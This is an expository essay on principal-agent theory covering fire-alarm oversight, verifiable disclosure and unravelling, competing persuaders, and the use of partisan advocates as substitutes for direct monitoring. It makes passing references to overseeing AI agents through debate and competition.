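# Competition, Reputation and Verification as Substitutes for Direct Monitoring

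## Why principals look for substitutes for direct monitoring

An agency problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, for work or advice that the agent knows more about, while the principal bears the results. Examples include patients and surgeons, shareholders and managers, legislatures and government departments, and companies and the AI systems that write their software. The simplest safeguard is direct monitoring, in which the principal inspects the agent's conduct or output. Where that fails, principals rely on other forces that may expose or deter bad work: the agent's rivals, occasional checks backed by penalties, the agent's desire to keep a good reputation, and customers or investors who can leave.

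A principal cannot fully observe what an agent does or knows. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, illustrate both problems with insurance. A driver who has bought a policy may start to drive recklessly, which is hidden conduct, or what economists call "moral hazard". Smokers know their own habits better than an insurer does and buy health insurance in large numbers, which is a problem of hidden knowledge called "adverse selection".

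The principal's time and competence both limit direct monitoring. Inspecting everything an agent does can take about as long as doing the work, which leaves little reason to delegate it. People who oversee AI agents face this problem when the agents' logs are longer than anyone has time to read. The principal may also inspect the work and be unable to tell whether it is good. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) give the example of a legislator who would need years to master tax policy or military strategy, if mastery is possible at all. Spending more on inspection eases the shortage of time but may not help a principal who can't judge the work.

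Delegation can still be safe. In the setting that Lupia and McCubbins study, an agent proposes a change and the principal accepts it or keeps the existing arrangement. If she knows enough to tell whether the proposal is better, she can reject anything harmful. If the agent's favourite proposal is also hers, she can at worst miss an improvement by rejecting it out of ignorance. Delegation can leave her worse off only if neither condition holds. Agents who share her aims are hard to find, so she must mostly rely on knowing enough to judge proposals. If she cannot inspect for herself, she has to learn from the agent or an informed third party, and both may have reasons to mislead her.

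### Talk, evidence and interests

Much depends on whether the informed party can offer verifiable evidence or only cheap talk. Cheap talk is a statement that a party can make freely and that nobody can check, such as a contractor's assurance that the foundations are solid. Verifiable evidence is a statement that the judge (whoever decides after hearing the parties, whether a principal, a juror or a buyer) can check once it is presented, so its holder can deceive by withholding it but not by faking it. A laboratory's signed test of the concrete comes close, because the buyer can confirm it with the laboratory.

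Two parties have opposed interests when anything that moves the judge's decision in favour of one hurts the other, as when two firms bid for a single contract. But if both firms would suffer from the buyer learning how the whole industry cuts corners, they share an interest in hiding it.

Claims that some arrangement "makes agents honest" are usually claims about an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own. Where some parties know more than others, theorists also require people to update their beliefs according to the laws of probability, taking into account how the speaker would behave in each possible case. In an equilibrium where the agent tells the truth, it could not gain by lying, given how the listener reacts, even if it had no moral objection to lying.

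### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known argument for letting others do the monitoring comes from a dispute about whether the United States Congress controls the executive agencies to which it gives wide powers. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that many scholars were looking for the wrong kind of supervision when they concluded that Congress had lost control because it seemed to put little effort into supervising agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups look for violations, gives them access to information, standing to challenge an agency in court and help in organising, and then waits for complaints.

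McCubbins and Schwartz explain why a legislature would prefer to wait for complaints by assuming that members of Congress want to win re-election, and so want credit for putting things right. A patrol spends most of its time on conduct that no voter minds, whereas a complaint comes from an aggrieved constituent who has already done the detective work. Congress can also choose who gets an alarm. Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that it can give the groups it wants to help easier access to an agency. On this view, quiet committees are consistent with firm control, because an agency that expects complaints behaves well beforehand.

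The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses "Police Patrols and Fire Alarms" as a section heading. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees continue to spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, so the preference for fire alarms over police patrols is a matter of degree.

A principal can rely on outsiders to raise an alarm only if they can see what the agent is doing, and they often see little in the cases where the principal sees least. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) describes this problem in intelligence, where most work is secret and the journalists, academics and interest groups who follow other parts of government have little to go on. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, contrasted this "black box" with the failings at the Walter Reed military hospital,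 which newspaper reporters brought to light. An alarm about the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping reached Congress only after a leak to the *New York Times*, and agencies punish leakers.

Outsiders who can observe an agent may report only part of what they see. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits. Clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them but stay silent when an official wrongly pays them, so a principal who hears only complaints will push officials towards approving claims. In courts, the problem can be too many reports. A judge who dissents from a lower court's ruling can alert the Supreme Court to a departure from its doctrine, but a judge with extreme views may dissent over minor matters so often that the higher court stops paying attention.

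Oversight that relies on complaints also requires the principal to respond to them. In *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, Bellodi matched 13 million public comments on proposed regulations to the places they came from. Members of Congress were more likely to criticise an agency, contact it privately or summon its officials when large numbers of people or groups from their own districts objected. Complaints from elsewhere presumably count for less, however sound they are. Responding does seem to make a difference. Using a dataset of more than 14,000 agency infractions, *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that those that became the subject of a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones. Committees choose which infractions to hold hearings on, so some of that difference may come from how they choose rather than from the hearings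 themselves.

### When an alarm carries information

The 1984 argument did not explain why Congress should believe the people who pull the alarm, given that they have a stake in the outcome. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) addresses this question with a model. An agency has made a proposal, and an informant who knows its contents tells the legislature whether it is better or worse than existing policy. The informant is free to lie, but an outside verifier then reveals the truth with probability *v*, and an informant caught lying incurs a penalty *t*. The legislature decides whether to pay for its own inspection, then accepts or rejects the proposal. The expected penalty for lying is *t* × *v*, so an informant lies only when the gain from lying would be greater than that.

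Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions that help the legislature learn:

- an expected penalty for lying
- some chance of verification
- an informant whose preferences resemble the legislature's
- costly action that the legislature can observe

The last condition helps because an agency that spends $100 on a proposal must expect at least $100 of benefit from it, so the legislature can infer that the change is not trivial. If all four conditions are missing, the informant's message is worthless, and if inspection is also too expensive, delegating power amounts to giving it away. Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary, and none is enough by itself.

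Learning here often means ruling out a possibility without learning the whole truth. In an example from *Who Controls?*, the legislature does not know whether an agency has proposed X or Y, and X would be bad for it. The informant gets $19 if the legislature accepts X, $24 if it accepts Y and $11 if it rejects the proposal, and a lie costs the informant $10. Persuading the legislature to accept X would gain the informant $8, which is less than the penalty for lying, while persuading it to accept Y would gain $13. A legislature that hears "this is better for you" can therefore conclude that the proposal is Y, but it still does not know whether Y is good for it.

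In a second example, policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, and each party's loss is the distance between the policy and its preferred point. The legislature prefers 0.5, the agency prefers 0.1, and existing policy is at 0.2. The legislature cannot see the agency's proposal and treats every point on the line as equally likely. It accepts because a random point is on average 0.25 away from 0.5, while existing policy is 0.3 away. But the agency has proposed 0.1, so the legislature's loss rises from 0.3 to 0.4, even though accepting maximised its expected payoff.

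Lupia and McCubbins then add an informant. The legislature thinks it 80% likely that the informant wants 0.5, as the legislature does, but the informant actually wants 0.1, like the agency. The informant says "better", the legislature wrongly believes it, and the loss is again 0.4, so the alarm has not helped. Next, they raise the expected penalty for lying from zero to 0.1. The lie would move policy from 0.2 to 0.1 and gain the informant 0.1, which no longer exceeds the penalty. The informant says "worse", the legislature rejects the proposal, and its loss falls to 0.3. Even with an honest alarm that blocks a bad proposal, policy is still far from 0.5, because the agency prefers existing policy to anything the legislature would accept in its place.

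*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* suggests that a principal can get a verifier by setting informants against each other, since an informant has reason to be careful when an adversary would enjoy wrecking their reputation. This should work best on issues that matter to several well-informed groups. Bawn adds that in regulation the informants are typically the winners and losers from a rule, whose views are more extreme than those of Congress or the agency. Legislators know roughly what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association each want from air-quality standards. If informants usually hold such views, a legislature can seldom count on finding a like-minded one, and credibility has to come from penalties, checks or the presence of an opponent.

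Even an opponent's accusations may not inform an audience that cannot check them. Cameron and Gordon argue that an election challenger has strong reasons to expose the incumbent's failures and could be highly informative, but only if voters can verify the charge with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls the charge fake, many voters disregard it, and it becomes cheap talk again.

### A worked example

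A small calculation can compare monitoring with its substitutes. An agent delivers a report that is sound with probability 0.8 and otherwise defective. The principal gains 10 from accepting a sound report, loses 30 from accepting a defective one, and gets 0 from rejecting a report. The principal can accept every report, or inspect every report at a cost of 4 each and catch every defect. A third option is to use a rival of the agent, who costs 1 per report, flags 90% of defective reports and never flags a sound one. The principal then rejects the flagged reports and accepts the rest.

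| What the principal does | Calculation | Expected value per report |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Inspect everything | 0.8 × 10 − 4 | 4 |
| Rely on the rival | 0.8 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 − 1 | 6.4 |

Using the rival is better than inspecting, even though the rival misses one defect in ten, because those misses cost only 0.6 per report and the rival is 3 cheaper than inspection. The rival would remain the better choice as long as it caught more than half of the defects. The example also shows both limits on direct monitoring. If inspection cost more than 6, the principal would do better to accept everything unread. If the principal inspected but could not tell a defect from sound work, the 4 spent on inspection would be wasted and the value would drop to −2.

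The value of 6.4 depends on the rival being honest. If the rival profits from every rejection and the principal cannot check its objections, the rival will object to everything. Its objections will then carry no information, and the principal will do best to ignore them. After the 1 already paid for the rival, the principal is left with a value of 1, which is worse than having no rival.

All these figures also assume that the report is sound with probability 0.8 whatever the principal does, but real agents adjust their conduct. If an agent who knew that nobody was looking let the share of sound reports slip from 0.8 to 0.75, accepting everything would be worth nothing. A good rival may push the share up. In the model in *A Theory of Strategic Oversight* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1995), a group can win concessions from an agency just by threatening to raise an alarm, but the legislature may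 not want what the group wants. Monitoring can also go too far. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, warns that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated.

### The main substitutes

Rivals with opposed interests have a reason to expose each other's faults, and debate between AI systems is a proposal to use that incentive to oversee them. It is an open question when rivals will tell a judge everything that matters and when they will gain more by staying silent together. Verification establishes whether a particular claim is true, but it takes resources, and a principal who verifies only occasionally has to work out how often to check and how heavily to penalize false claims so that the agent does better by being honest. Reputation is what others believe about an agent from its record, to the extent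 that those beliefs affect its future business. It protects the principal only if that business is worth more to the agent than what it could gain by betraying the principal now. Market discipline is pressure from customers, lenders or investors who can take their business elsewhere, and it works only if they can tell which agents deserve to lose that business.

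## When rivals with opposed interests disclose the truth

A party that holds verifiable evidence may disclose all of it even without rivals or a legal duty to disclose. Economists call the reasoning "unravelling" because general silence ends as the parties with the best news disclose it, followed by those with the next best. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) set out the argument for a seller and a buyer. It holds only if the buyer knows a good deal about the seller and draws the right inference from silence. Rivals are most useful to a buyer who cannot draw that inference.

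### One seller and a sceptical buyer

Suppose a seller has an item worth $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500 to a buyer, depending on its quality, and the buyer thinks each value is equally likely. The seller wants the highest possible price and has a certificate that proves the item's quality. The seller can show or withhold the certificate but cannot forge one. The buyer pays what she expects the item to be worth, given what she has seen.

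If all sellers kept quiet, the buyer would pay $300, so sellers with $400 and $500 items would do better to show their certificates. Once they do, an uncertified item can only come from the bottom three levels, and the buyer pays $200 for it. The seller of a $300 item now has a reason to show a certificate too, and the price of an uncertified item falls to $150. The seller of a $200 item then does the same, and the buyer can conclude that an uncertified item is worth $100. The seller of a $100 item gains nothing by showing a certificate, but the buyer knows the quality anyway.

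None of these rounds has to take place. A buyer who can think them through treats silence as a sign of the lowest quality from the start, and a seller who foresees this shows the certificate at once. Vague statements don't help the seller either. In Grossman's example, a box holds up to 100 apples and the label reads "at least six". The box must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. In general, the buyer assumes the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed.

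Milgrom gives a short proof that the seller cannot do better by concealing something. Let θ be the item's quality, *x* the seller's evidence and *r*(*x*) what the seller reports. The seller could always show everything, so the chosen report must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the item:

E[θ | *r*(*x*)] ≥ E[θ | *x*] for every *x*.

A rational buyer's estimates must average to the true average quality, however much she learns, so the two sides of this inequality have the same average. Since one side is never below the other, they must be equal everywhere. The buyer could overpay for bad items only if she underpaid for good ones, which the sellers of good items can always prevent.

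In Grossman's model, even a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, and so has no reputation to protect, cannot mislead a rational buyer.

### What the buyer has to know

The argument has several premises:

- The seller has the evidence, and the buyer knows that.
- The buyer knows what the seller could have shown, so she notices when something is missing.
- The buyer knows which way the seller wants to push her.
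- The seller cannot lie, and showing and checking the evidence cost nothing.
- The buyer draws the sceptical inference from silence.

Omissions can be hard to notice. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few real buyers can do. Grossman concedes that a house may have so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask about. He also warns that if the law requires sellers to disclose everything relevant, those who fear lawsuits will include heaps of irrelevant material, and buyers will have to find the important facts in it.

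Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. If a salesman has twenty test results and the buyer can absorb three, there is an equilibrium in which he reports the three best. The buyer is not fooled, because she assumes the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three. But she learns much less than the salesman knows.

Grossman says that the disclosure result also fails when disclosure is costly. If showing the certificate cost $120, the seller of a $200 item would keep quiet, since the buyer never pays less than $100 and speaking could raise the price by at most $100. Silence would then no longer prove that the item was the worst. Grossman suggests warranties as a partial remedy. A used-car dealer may have no cheap way to prove how well the last owner treated a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. A full warranty means the buyer does not need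 to know the car's quality, and she has reason to be suspicious if a dealer refuses to offer one.

The seller may also have no evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that a 1985 model by Dye allows for this, so a seller with bad news can pretend to have none. Suppose that half of the sellers in the example have no certificate, whatever the quality of their items. Of every 100 sellers, 50 then have nothing to show, and their items are worth $300 on average. Another 20 have certificates for the bottom two levels, worth $150 on average, and also stay silent. The buyer can't tell these 70 sellers apart and pays each about $257. Sellers with certificates for $300 or more still show them, but those with lower certificates never do, however sceptical the buyer is.

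### Adding a rival

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that when interested parties can offer verifiable evidence, competition between them may be unnecessary to bring out everything relevant, though lawyers and politicians often assume that competition is what does so. It may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the parties want. The sceptical buyer described above meets these conditions and learns the truth from a single seller.

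When the judge is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough to bring out the truth, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a naive buyer reads certificates correctly but infers nothing when no certificate is shown, so she pays $300 in that case. Now add a rival who has a copy of the certificate and gains whenever the price falls. The seller shows the certificate if the item is worth more than $300, and the rival shows it if the item is worth less.

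| True worth | Sceptical buyer, seller only | Naive buyer, seller only | Naive buyer, seller and rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $300 | $100 |
| $200 | $200 | $300 | $200 |
| $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $400 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The same reasoning applies to other decisions. If the judge is about to decide wrongly and switching to the right decision would hurt one party, it would help the other, because their interests are opposed. The party it helps therefore proves the truth. The judge only has to understand a proof when she sees one, and can do so without knowing what evidence exists, what either party wants or why anyone stayed silent. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state in *Competition in Persuasion* that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, in every possible state of the world, some party wants the judge to know that state.

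The requirement that interests be "sufficiently opposed" is demanding, because for every mistake the judge might make, at least one rival must want to correct it. Rival bidders who all cut the same corners do not meet it, since none of them will tell the buyer.

Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition can protect a naive judge who is trying to advance the parties' welfare, such as an arbitrator dividing a family business. If the right decision gives the parties more in total than the wrong one, at least one of them must gain from it and so has a reason to prove it is right. In other settings, the judge needs both competing parties and her own scepticism.

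### When a rival lacks evidence, proof or a reason to speak

The table assumes that both parties have the certificate. But *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) models a setting in which each party wants to push the judge's belief up or down, may have received no information, and cannot prove that it received none. To get a sense of how much a rival helps in this setting, suppose that in the five-level example the seller and the rival each have an independent 50% chance of holding a copy of the certificate, and that the buyer is fully rational.

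The seller shows certificates for items worth more than $300, and the rival shows certificates for items worth less. Whether the item is good or bad, there is an even chance that both stay silent, so the buyer learns nothing from their silence and pays $300. Her price is wrong by $60 on average, compared with $86 with the seller alone. The average error would also be $60 with a neutral inspector who had an even chance of holding the certificate and always showed it. The two biased parties therefore inform the buyer as well as one honest party would, but they cannot supply evidence that neither has. They may do better when each has its own finding. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1998 result by Shin that two adversaries with independent findings always give the judge more information than she would get from seeing a single finding directly.

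Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied speakers who take turns and can prove only some of their claims. They found that "surprisingly little provability is needed" for the judge to infer the truth when the judge knows nothing about the speakers except that their preferences conflict.

A simple rule for the five-level example shows how this can work. The seller names a quality level, and the buyer believes it unless the rival proves it false, in which case she pays only $100. The seller does best by naming the true level, because exaggerating gains nothing and understating the quality lowers the price. This works without anyone proving the true level, since the rival only needs to be able to refute an exaggeration, for instance by pointing to a crack in a vase the seller called flawless. But the rule fails if the rival can fake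 the crack. When both sides can doctor evidence without much difficulty, whoever is judging may face two contradictory stories and have no way to choose between them.

Even a rival with proof will generally leave an error uncorrected if presenting the proof costs more than the rival would gain. If showing the certificate costs $120, the rival won't correct a naive buyer who pays $300 for a $200 item, because the rival would gain only $100. If the item is worth $100, the rival would gain $200 and will correct her. Finding evidence can cost much more than showing it.

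### When competition hides information

Parties often have to decide what to reveal before they know the truth, as when a company commissions a clinical trial. Gentzkow and Kamenica study this choice and give an example in which competition leaves consumers with no information.

Two pharmaceutical companies each make a drug. For any given consumer, each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective, independently of the other. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half are cautious, and buy the better drug only if the chance that it is highly effective exceeds 50%. Each company either reveals nothing or lets every consumer find out whether its own drug works for them, and each wants as large a share of consumers as possible. Their shares are as follows, with firm 1's first:

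| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals its drug's efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reveals nothing** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| **Firm 1 reveals its drug's efficacy** | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

If neither firm reveals anything, the cautious consumers stay away and the firms split the rest. If only firm 1 reveals, 20% of consumers learn that its drug works for them and buy it, which gives firm 1 a share of 0.20. Among the other 80%, those who always buy something buy firm 2's untested drug, which gives firm 2 a share of 0.40. If both firms reveal, 36% of the cautious consumers find at least one drug that works for them, so total sales rise to 0.68.

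Firm 1 sells more by revealing nothing, whatever firm 2 does. It sells 0.25 instead of 0.20 if firm 2 also reveals nothing, and 0.40 instead of 0.34 if firm 2 discloses. The same is true for firm 2, so neither firm reveals anything. If the firms had colluded to maximize their combined sales, both would have revealed everything, and consumers would have been better off.

Sceptical consumers cannot fix this. Unravelling works because a seller who knows that the product is good has a reason to prove it, which makes silence suspicious. Here, the firms choose whether to test before anyone knows how the drugs will perform, so refusing to test is no evidence that a drug is bad, and consumers should expect an untested drug to be average.

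If customers and motives stay the same but each firm can also test its rival's drug, the firms end up revealing everything. When neither has revealed anything, firm 1 can raise its share from 0.25 to 0.40 by revealing firm 2's efficacy. That leaves firm 2 with 0.20, which it can raise to 0.34 by revealing firm 1's efficacy. As long as either drug remains untested, its maker's rival gains by testing it.

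### A condition for competition to help

Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize the example by asking when competing parties are sure to reveal at least as much as colluding ones. The answer depends on whether the available tests are what they call "Blackwell-connected". This means that, whatever the other parties do, each party can add a test of its own to give the public any result that is more informative and that the parties could have reached together.

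To state the condition formally, let Πᵢ be the set of tests, or "signals", available to party *i*. Let π be a list of tests, one for each party, and let π₋ᵢ be the tests that everyone except *i* has chosen. Let ⟨π⟩ be the distribution of beliefs that a rational observer could hold after seeing all the results. One distribution is more informative than another, written ⪰, if it spreads beliefs further around the same average, as stronger evidence does. The tests are Blackwell-connected if:

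for every party *i*, every feasible π and every π₋ᵢ such that ⟨π⟩ ⪰ ⟨π₋ᵢ⟩, there is a test πᵢ in Πᵢ for which ⟨π₋ᵢ ∪ πᵢ⟩ = ⟨π⟩.

If this condition holds, the outcome under collusion can never be more informative than an equilibrium under competition, whatever the parties want. If it fails, collusion would reveal more for some preferences. The main step of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that collusion would reveal more than some competitive equilibrium. Collusion maximizes the parties' total payoff, so at least one party must prefer the collusive outcome. But that party could and would have produced the extra information alone, so the competitive outcome was not an equilibrium.

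The condition holds if each party can commission as many independent trials as it likes, because any party can then add the trials that the others left out. It fails if each party can run only a limited number, because two parties can then learn more together than either can alone. It also fails if each party must run either no trials or at least two, because if the others have run two, it cannot bring the total to exactly three.

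What rivals are able to test matters for policy. Suppose two drug companies propose a joint venture that would coordinate their clinical trials. If each can commission any number of trials covering both drugs, the venture cannot leave consumers better informed, whatever the pattern of demand. If each can test only its own drug, the venture might help consumers, and a regulator would have to study demand to find out.

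A limit on evidence can matter even when one party wants the truth to come out, as a case about genetically modified food shows. Firm G's product contains modified ingredients and firm N's does not. G loses many sales to doubts about safety, and N gains a few. If either firm could settle the question alone, G would do so. But if each firm's study can only be so precise, G does the best study it can and N does none. If they decided jointly, they would do two studies, because G's gain from the second would exceed N's loss. G would pay N to do it, but in the model they cannot write such a contract.

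In a similar example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two news outlets choose between a quick report that uses public information and a thorough one. Weak reporters take longer to be thorough, so a thorough report also reveals how good an outlet's staff are, which puts the outlet at a disadvantage against a rival that rushed. If both outlets care little about the public interest, both rush. An embargo on early reports removes the advantage of rushing, but an outlet that cares only about sales may still leave the thorough reporting to its competitor. Competition is sure to do no harm only if each outlet can also report everything the other could have found.

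The general result rests on several assumptions. The parties have no private information when they choose their tests, and everyone sees the results, so nobody can hide a bad one. Tests are free. The parties also choose simultaneously. This matters because, if they took turns, a party might withhold something it would like the public to know, for fear of provoking a more damaging reply. Finally, the judge absorbs all the evidence without effort, so no party can drown out another's evidence with useless messages. This last assumption is doubtful in lawsuits, where one side can send the other a huge volume of documents.

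The result is also weaker than it may look. It only compares competition with collusion, so if colluding parties would reveal nothing, it still holds when competitors reveal nothing too. If all parties have the same tests and the condition holds, revealing everything they can is always an equilibrium, even when all of them would rather reveal as little as possible. Once one party has disclosed everything, the others cannot undo it, so they gain nothing by withholding. A principal can therefore predict little about what rivals will actually do from the existence of an honest equilibrium, and would like to know that there is no other.

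### Full disclosure in every equilibrium

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a result of this stronger kind for parties whose interests are completely opposed. In their model, two or more parties choose tests without knowing the truth, and the judge sees all the results. Each party's payoff depends on the judge's final beliefs, and the payoffs always sum to zero. Given the truth, the test results are independent of one another.

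Suppose a judge convicts a defendant if the probability of guilt is at least 60%. The prosecutor wants convictions, the defence wants acquittals, and 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor acts alone and chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 20 of the 70 innocent ones, a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 30/50, or exactly 60%, so the judge convicts all 50.

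The defence can respond with a test that conclusively proves guilt in 4% of guilty cases and otherwise shows nothing. This helps the defence because, when the test shows nothing, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty drops from 60% to 59%, and the judge acquits. Convictions fall from 50 per 100 defendants to 1.2. The prosecutor would now do far better to prove the whole truth in every case and get 30 convictions per 100.

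The general proof builds on this last point. Either side can guarantee itself the full-disclosure result, here 30 convictions, by revealing everything. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than that in any equilibrium. But if one side leaves some doubt, the other can exploit it. Suppose the defence's test sometimes leaves doubt. The prosecutor can then choose a test that sometimes produces very strong but not quite conclusive evidence of guilt. Unless the defence's test then reveals the truth, the judge's belief in guilt ends up between 60% and certainty, where the prosecutor does better than under full disclosure. Since no equilibrium can allow this, every equilibrium must reveal the truth.

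With two possible states, such as guilt and innocence, every equilibrium reveals the truth if and only if the parties' payoffs are not linear. A payoff is linear if a party gains as much from a rise in the judge's belief as it loses from an equal fall. Tests cannot change the judge's belief on average, so a party with a linear payoff is indifferent to all of them. With more states, Ravindran and Cui require preferences to be "globally nonlinear", which means that for each pair of states, some party's payoff is nonlinear when the judge has ruled out all the others.

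They regard linear payoffs as a rare coincidence, but haggling over a price can produce them. The seller in the five-level example gains a dollar whenever the buyer's estimate rises by a dollar, and the rival loses one. If neither knew the item's quality, neither would have any reason to test it. The theorem is better suited to decisions with a threshold, such as a verdict or a vote on a bill, because a small shift in belief can change the result.

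When a judge must choose one of several actions, opposed parties reveal enough for her to choose the best one, except in coincidental cases where someone is exactly indifferent between two actions. They need not reveal more than that. Suppose a legislator should support a climate bill if the likely damage is severe or catastrophic and oppose it if the damage is slight. Rival lobbyists will establish whether the damage is slight, but may never settle whether it is severe or catastrophic, since the answer would not change the vote.

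Interests do not have to be perfectly opposed. Ravindran and Cui note that if payoffs are close to ones that satisfy their conditions, every equilibrium is close to full disclosure. Full disclosure also follows if some of the parties have opposed interests of the right kind, whatever the others want. If the judge has only two options and the payoffs depend only on which she picks, two parties who prefer different options are enough.

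*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) relaxes the requirement in another way, for a person who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her aims. The main condition is that her preferences are close to some weighted average of the systems' preferences, as might happen if one system overrates a treatment that another underrates. Under further assumptions, competition between the systems serves her about as well as a single system that shared her aims completely. In the paper's simulations, competition reliably improved the user's results when the main condition held.

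Limits on the available tests are harder to overcome. Ravindran and Cui show that if each party can choose only from a very restricted set of independent tests, full disclosure is no longer certain, and adding an opponent can even leave the judge with less information. A version of the result still holds if each party has only one type of trial but can repeat it as often as it likes. Full disclosure is less likely when each party can reveal only its own quality, like the drug companies that could not test each other's products. Ravindran and Cui cite two earlier models of this kind, and in both the only equilibrium leaves part of the truth hidden.

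## Paying rivals to search for evidence

A party can only disclose evidence that somebody has found, and finding it may take months. A principal with no time to search must pay someone else to do so, which creates a new agency problem because she cannot see how hard that person searches. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that she may do better to hire two partisans, each searching for evidence on one side, than one neutral investigator who searches on both. Their argument concerns the cost of motivating people, so it applies even if the investigator is unbiased and the principal understands everything she is shown.

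### Two advocates or one investigator

Suppose a prime minister must raise a department's budget, cut it or leave it unchanged. Searching for evidence in favour of raising it takes effort worth *K* and succeeds with probability *a*, and so does searching for evidence in favour of cutting it. The two searches succeed or fail independently. If only one kind of evidence turns up, she moves the budget in that direction. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and she leaves the budget unchanged, as she does when neither turns up.

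The prime minister can recognise good evidence, but a court would struggle to enforce a contract that paid for it. Anyone can see what she decided, though. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model and, like Dewatripont and Tirole, let pay depend only on the decision. They also assume that the principal cannot fine the people she hires.

A neutral investigator must earn more when the budget changes than when it doesn't, since he could get an unchanged budget by doing nothing. Let *w* be his payment for a change in either direction. The budget changes with probability *a* if he searches on one side and 2*a*(1 − *a*) if he searches on both. He prefers to search on both if

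2*a*(1 − *a*)*w* − 2*K* ≥ *aw* − *K*, which means *w* ≥ *K*/[*a*(1 − 2*a*)].

An advocate for a higher budget gets paid only if the budget rises. If the opposing advocate is also searching, this happens when her own search succeeds and the other fails, which has probability *a*(1 − *a*). She therefore searches if *w* ≥ *K*/[*a*(1 − *a*)]. With *a* = 0.3 and *K* = 1, the figures are as follows:

| | Neutral investigator | Each advocate |
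|---|---|---|
| Payment when successful | 8.33 | 4.76 |
| Probability of payment | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Expected pay | 3.5 | 1 |
| Total expected wage bill | 3.5 | 2 |

The neutral investigator is expensive because his second find can undo his first. With probability 0.21, his second search produces a change that would not otherwise have happened, but with probability 0.09 it cancels a find he has already made, so the extra effort raises his chance of payment by only 0.12. An advocate's own find never counts against her, so she will work for just the cost of her effort.

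The saving comes from tying each person's pay to one side, not just from dividing the work between two people. If each searched on one side but both were paid for a change in either direction, each would still risk cancelling the other's find and losing the payment. Each would need to be paid 8.33 for a change, and the total bill would be 7.

The problem gets worse as investigators get better, with the neutral investigator's expected pay rising from 2.25 when *a* is 0.1 to 6 when *a* is 0.4. Once *a* reaches one half, no payment based on the decision will get him to search on both sides, because a second search is at least as likely to cancel what the first search found as to produce a change.

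These figures also depend on him committing to both searches before seeing either result. If he can see the first result before deciding whether to continue, decision-based pay fails at every value of *a*. Suppose he first looks for evidence for a rise. If he finds some, he will look for evidence for a cut only if an unchanged budget pays him more than a rise. If he finds none, he will continue only if a cut pays him more than an unchanged budget. But if pay meets both conditions, finding evidence for a rise can only reduce his pay, so he would not have looked for it.

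*Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (Kusterer, 2014) reports a laboratory test of the underlying incentive problem, which Kusterer and Eva Hoppe ran with 474 students. Students playing merchants hired one or two sales agents, also played by students, to promote two products. When the products competed, promoting one raised its chance of sale by 50 percentage points and lowered the other's by 30. Both products were promoted in 37% of the groups with one agent and 75% of those with two. When the products did not compete, single agents promoted both 88% of the time, and merchants earned more with one agent than with two.

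The incentive problem was therefore real, but solving it by hiring two agents did not raise the merchants' earnings. When the products competed, merchants earned an average of €7.50 with one agent and €7.20 with two, a difference that was not statistically significant. Merchants with two agents paid more in wages, and many single agents responded to a generous offer with more effort than their own interests required. The experiment supports using advocates only indirectly, because the students were selling products rather than looking for evidence.

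### Paying for evidence, and hiding it

In the budget example, advocates have an advantage only if the prime minister cannot pay for evidence directly. If she could promise 3.33 for each find, a neutral investigator would expect to earn 1 from each search and would carry out both for a total of 2, the same as the advocates. Bug bounties work this way, as do schemes that reward AI critics for each fault they find. But someone has to decide which finds deserve payment.

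*Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that base pay on the information provided as well as the decision, and finds that partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones. One possible reason is that people who care about the outcome will do some of the searching without being paid for it.

Charging the investigator a fee in advance would also close the gap in the example. If he paid the prime minister 1.5 for the job, his net expected pay would fall from 3.5 to 2. But he would have to risk his own money on a decision he does not control, and the fee would not help once *a* reached one half.

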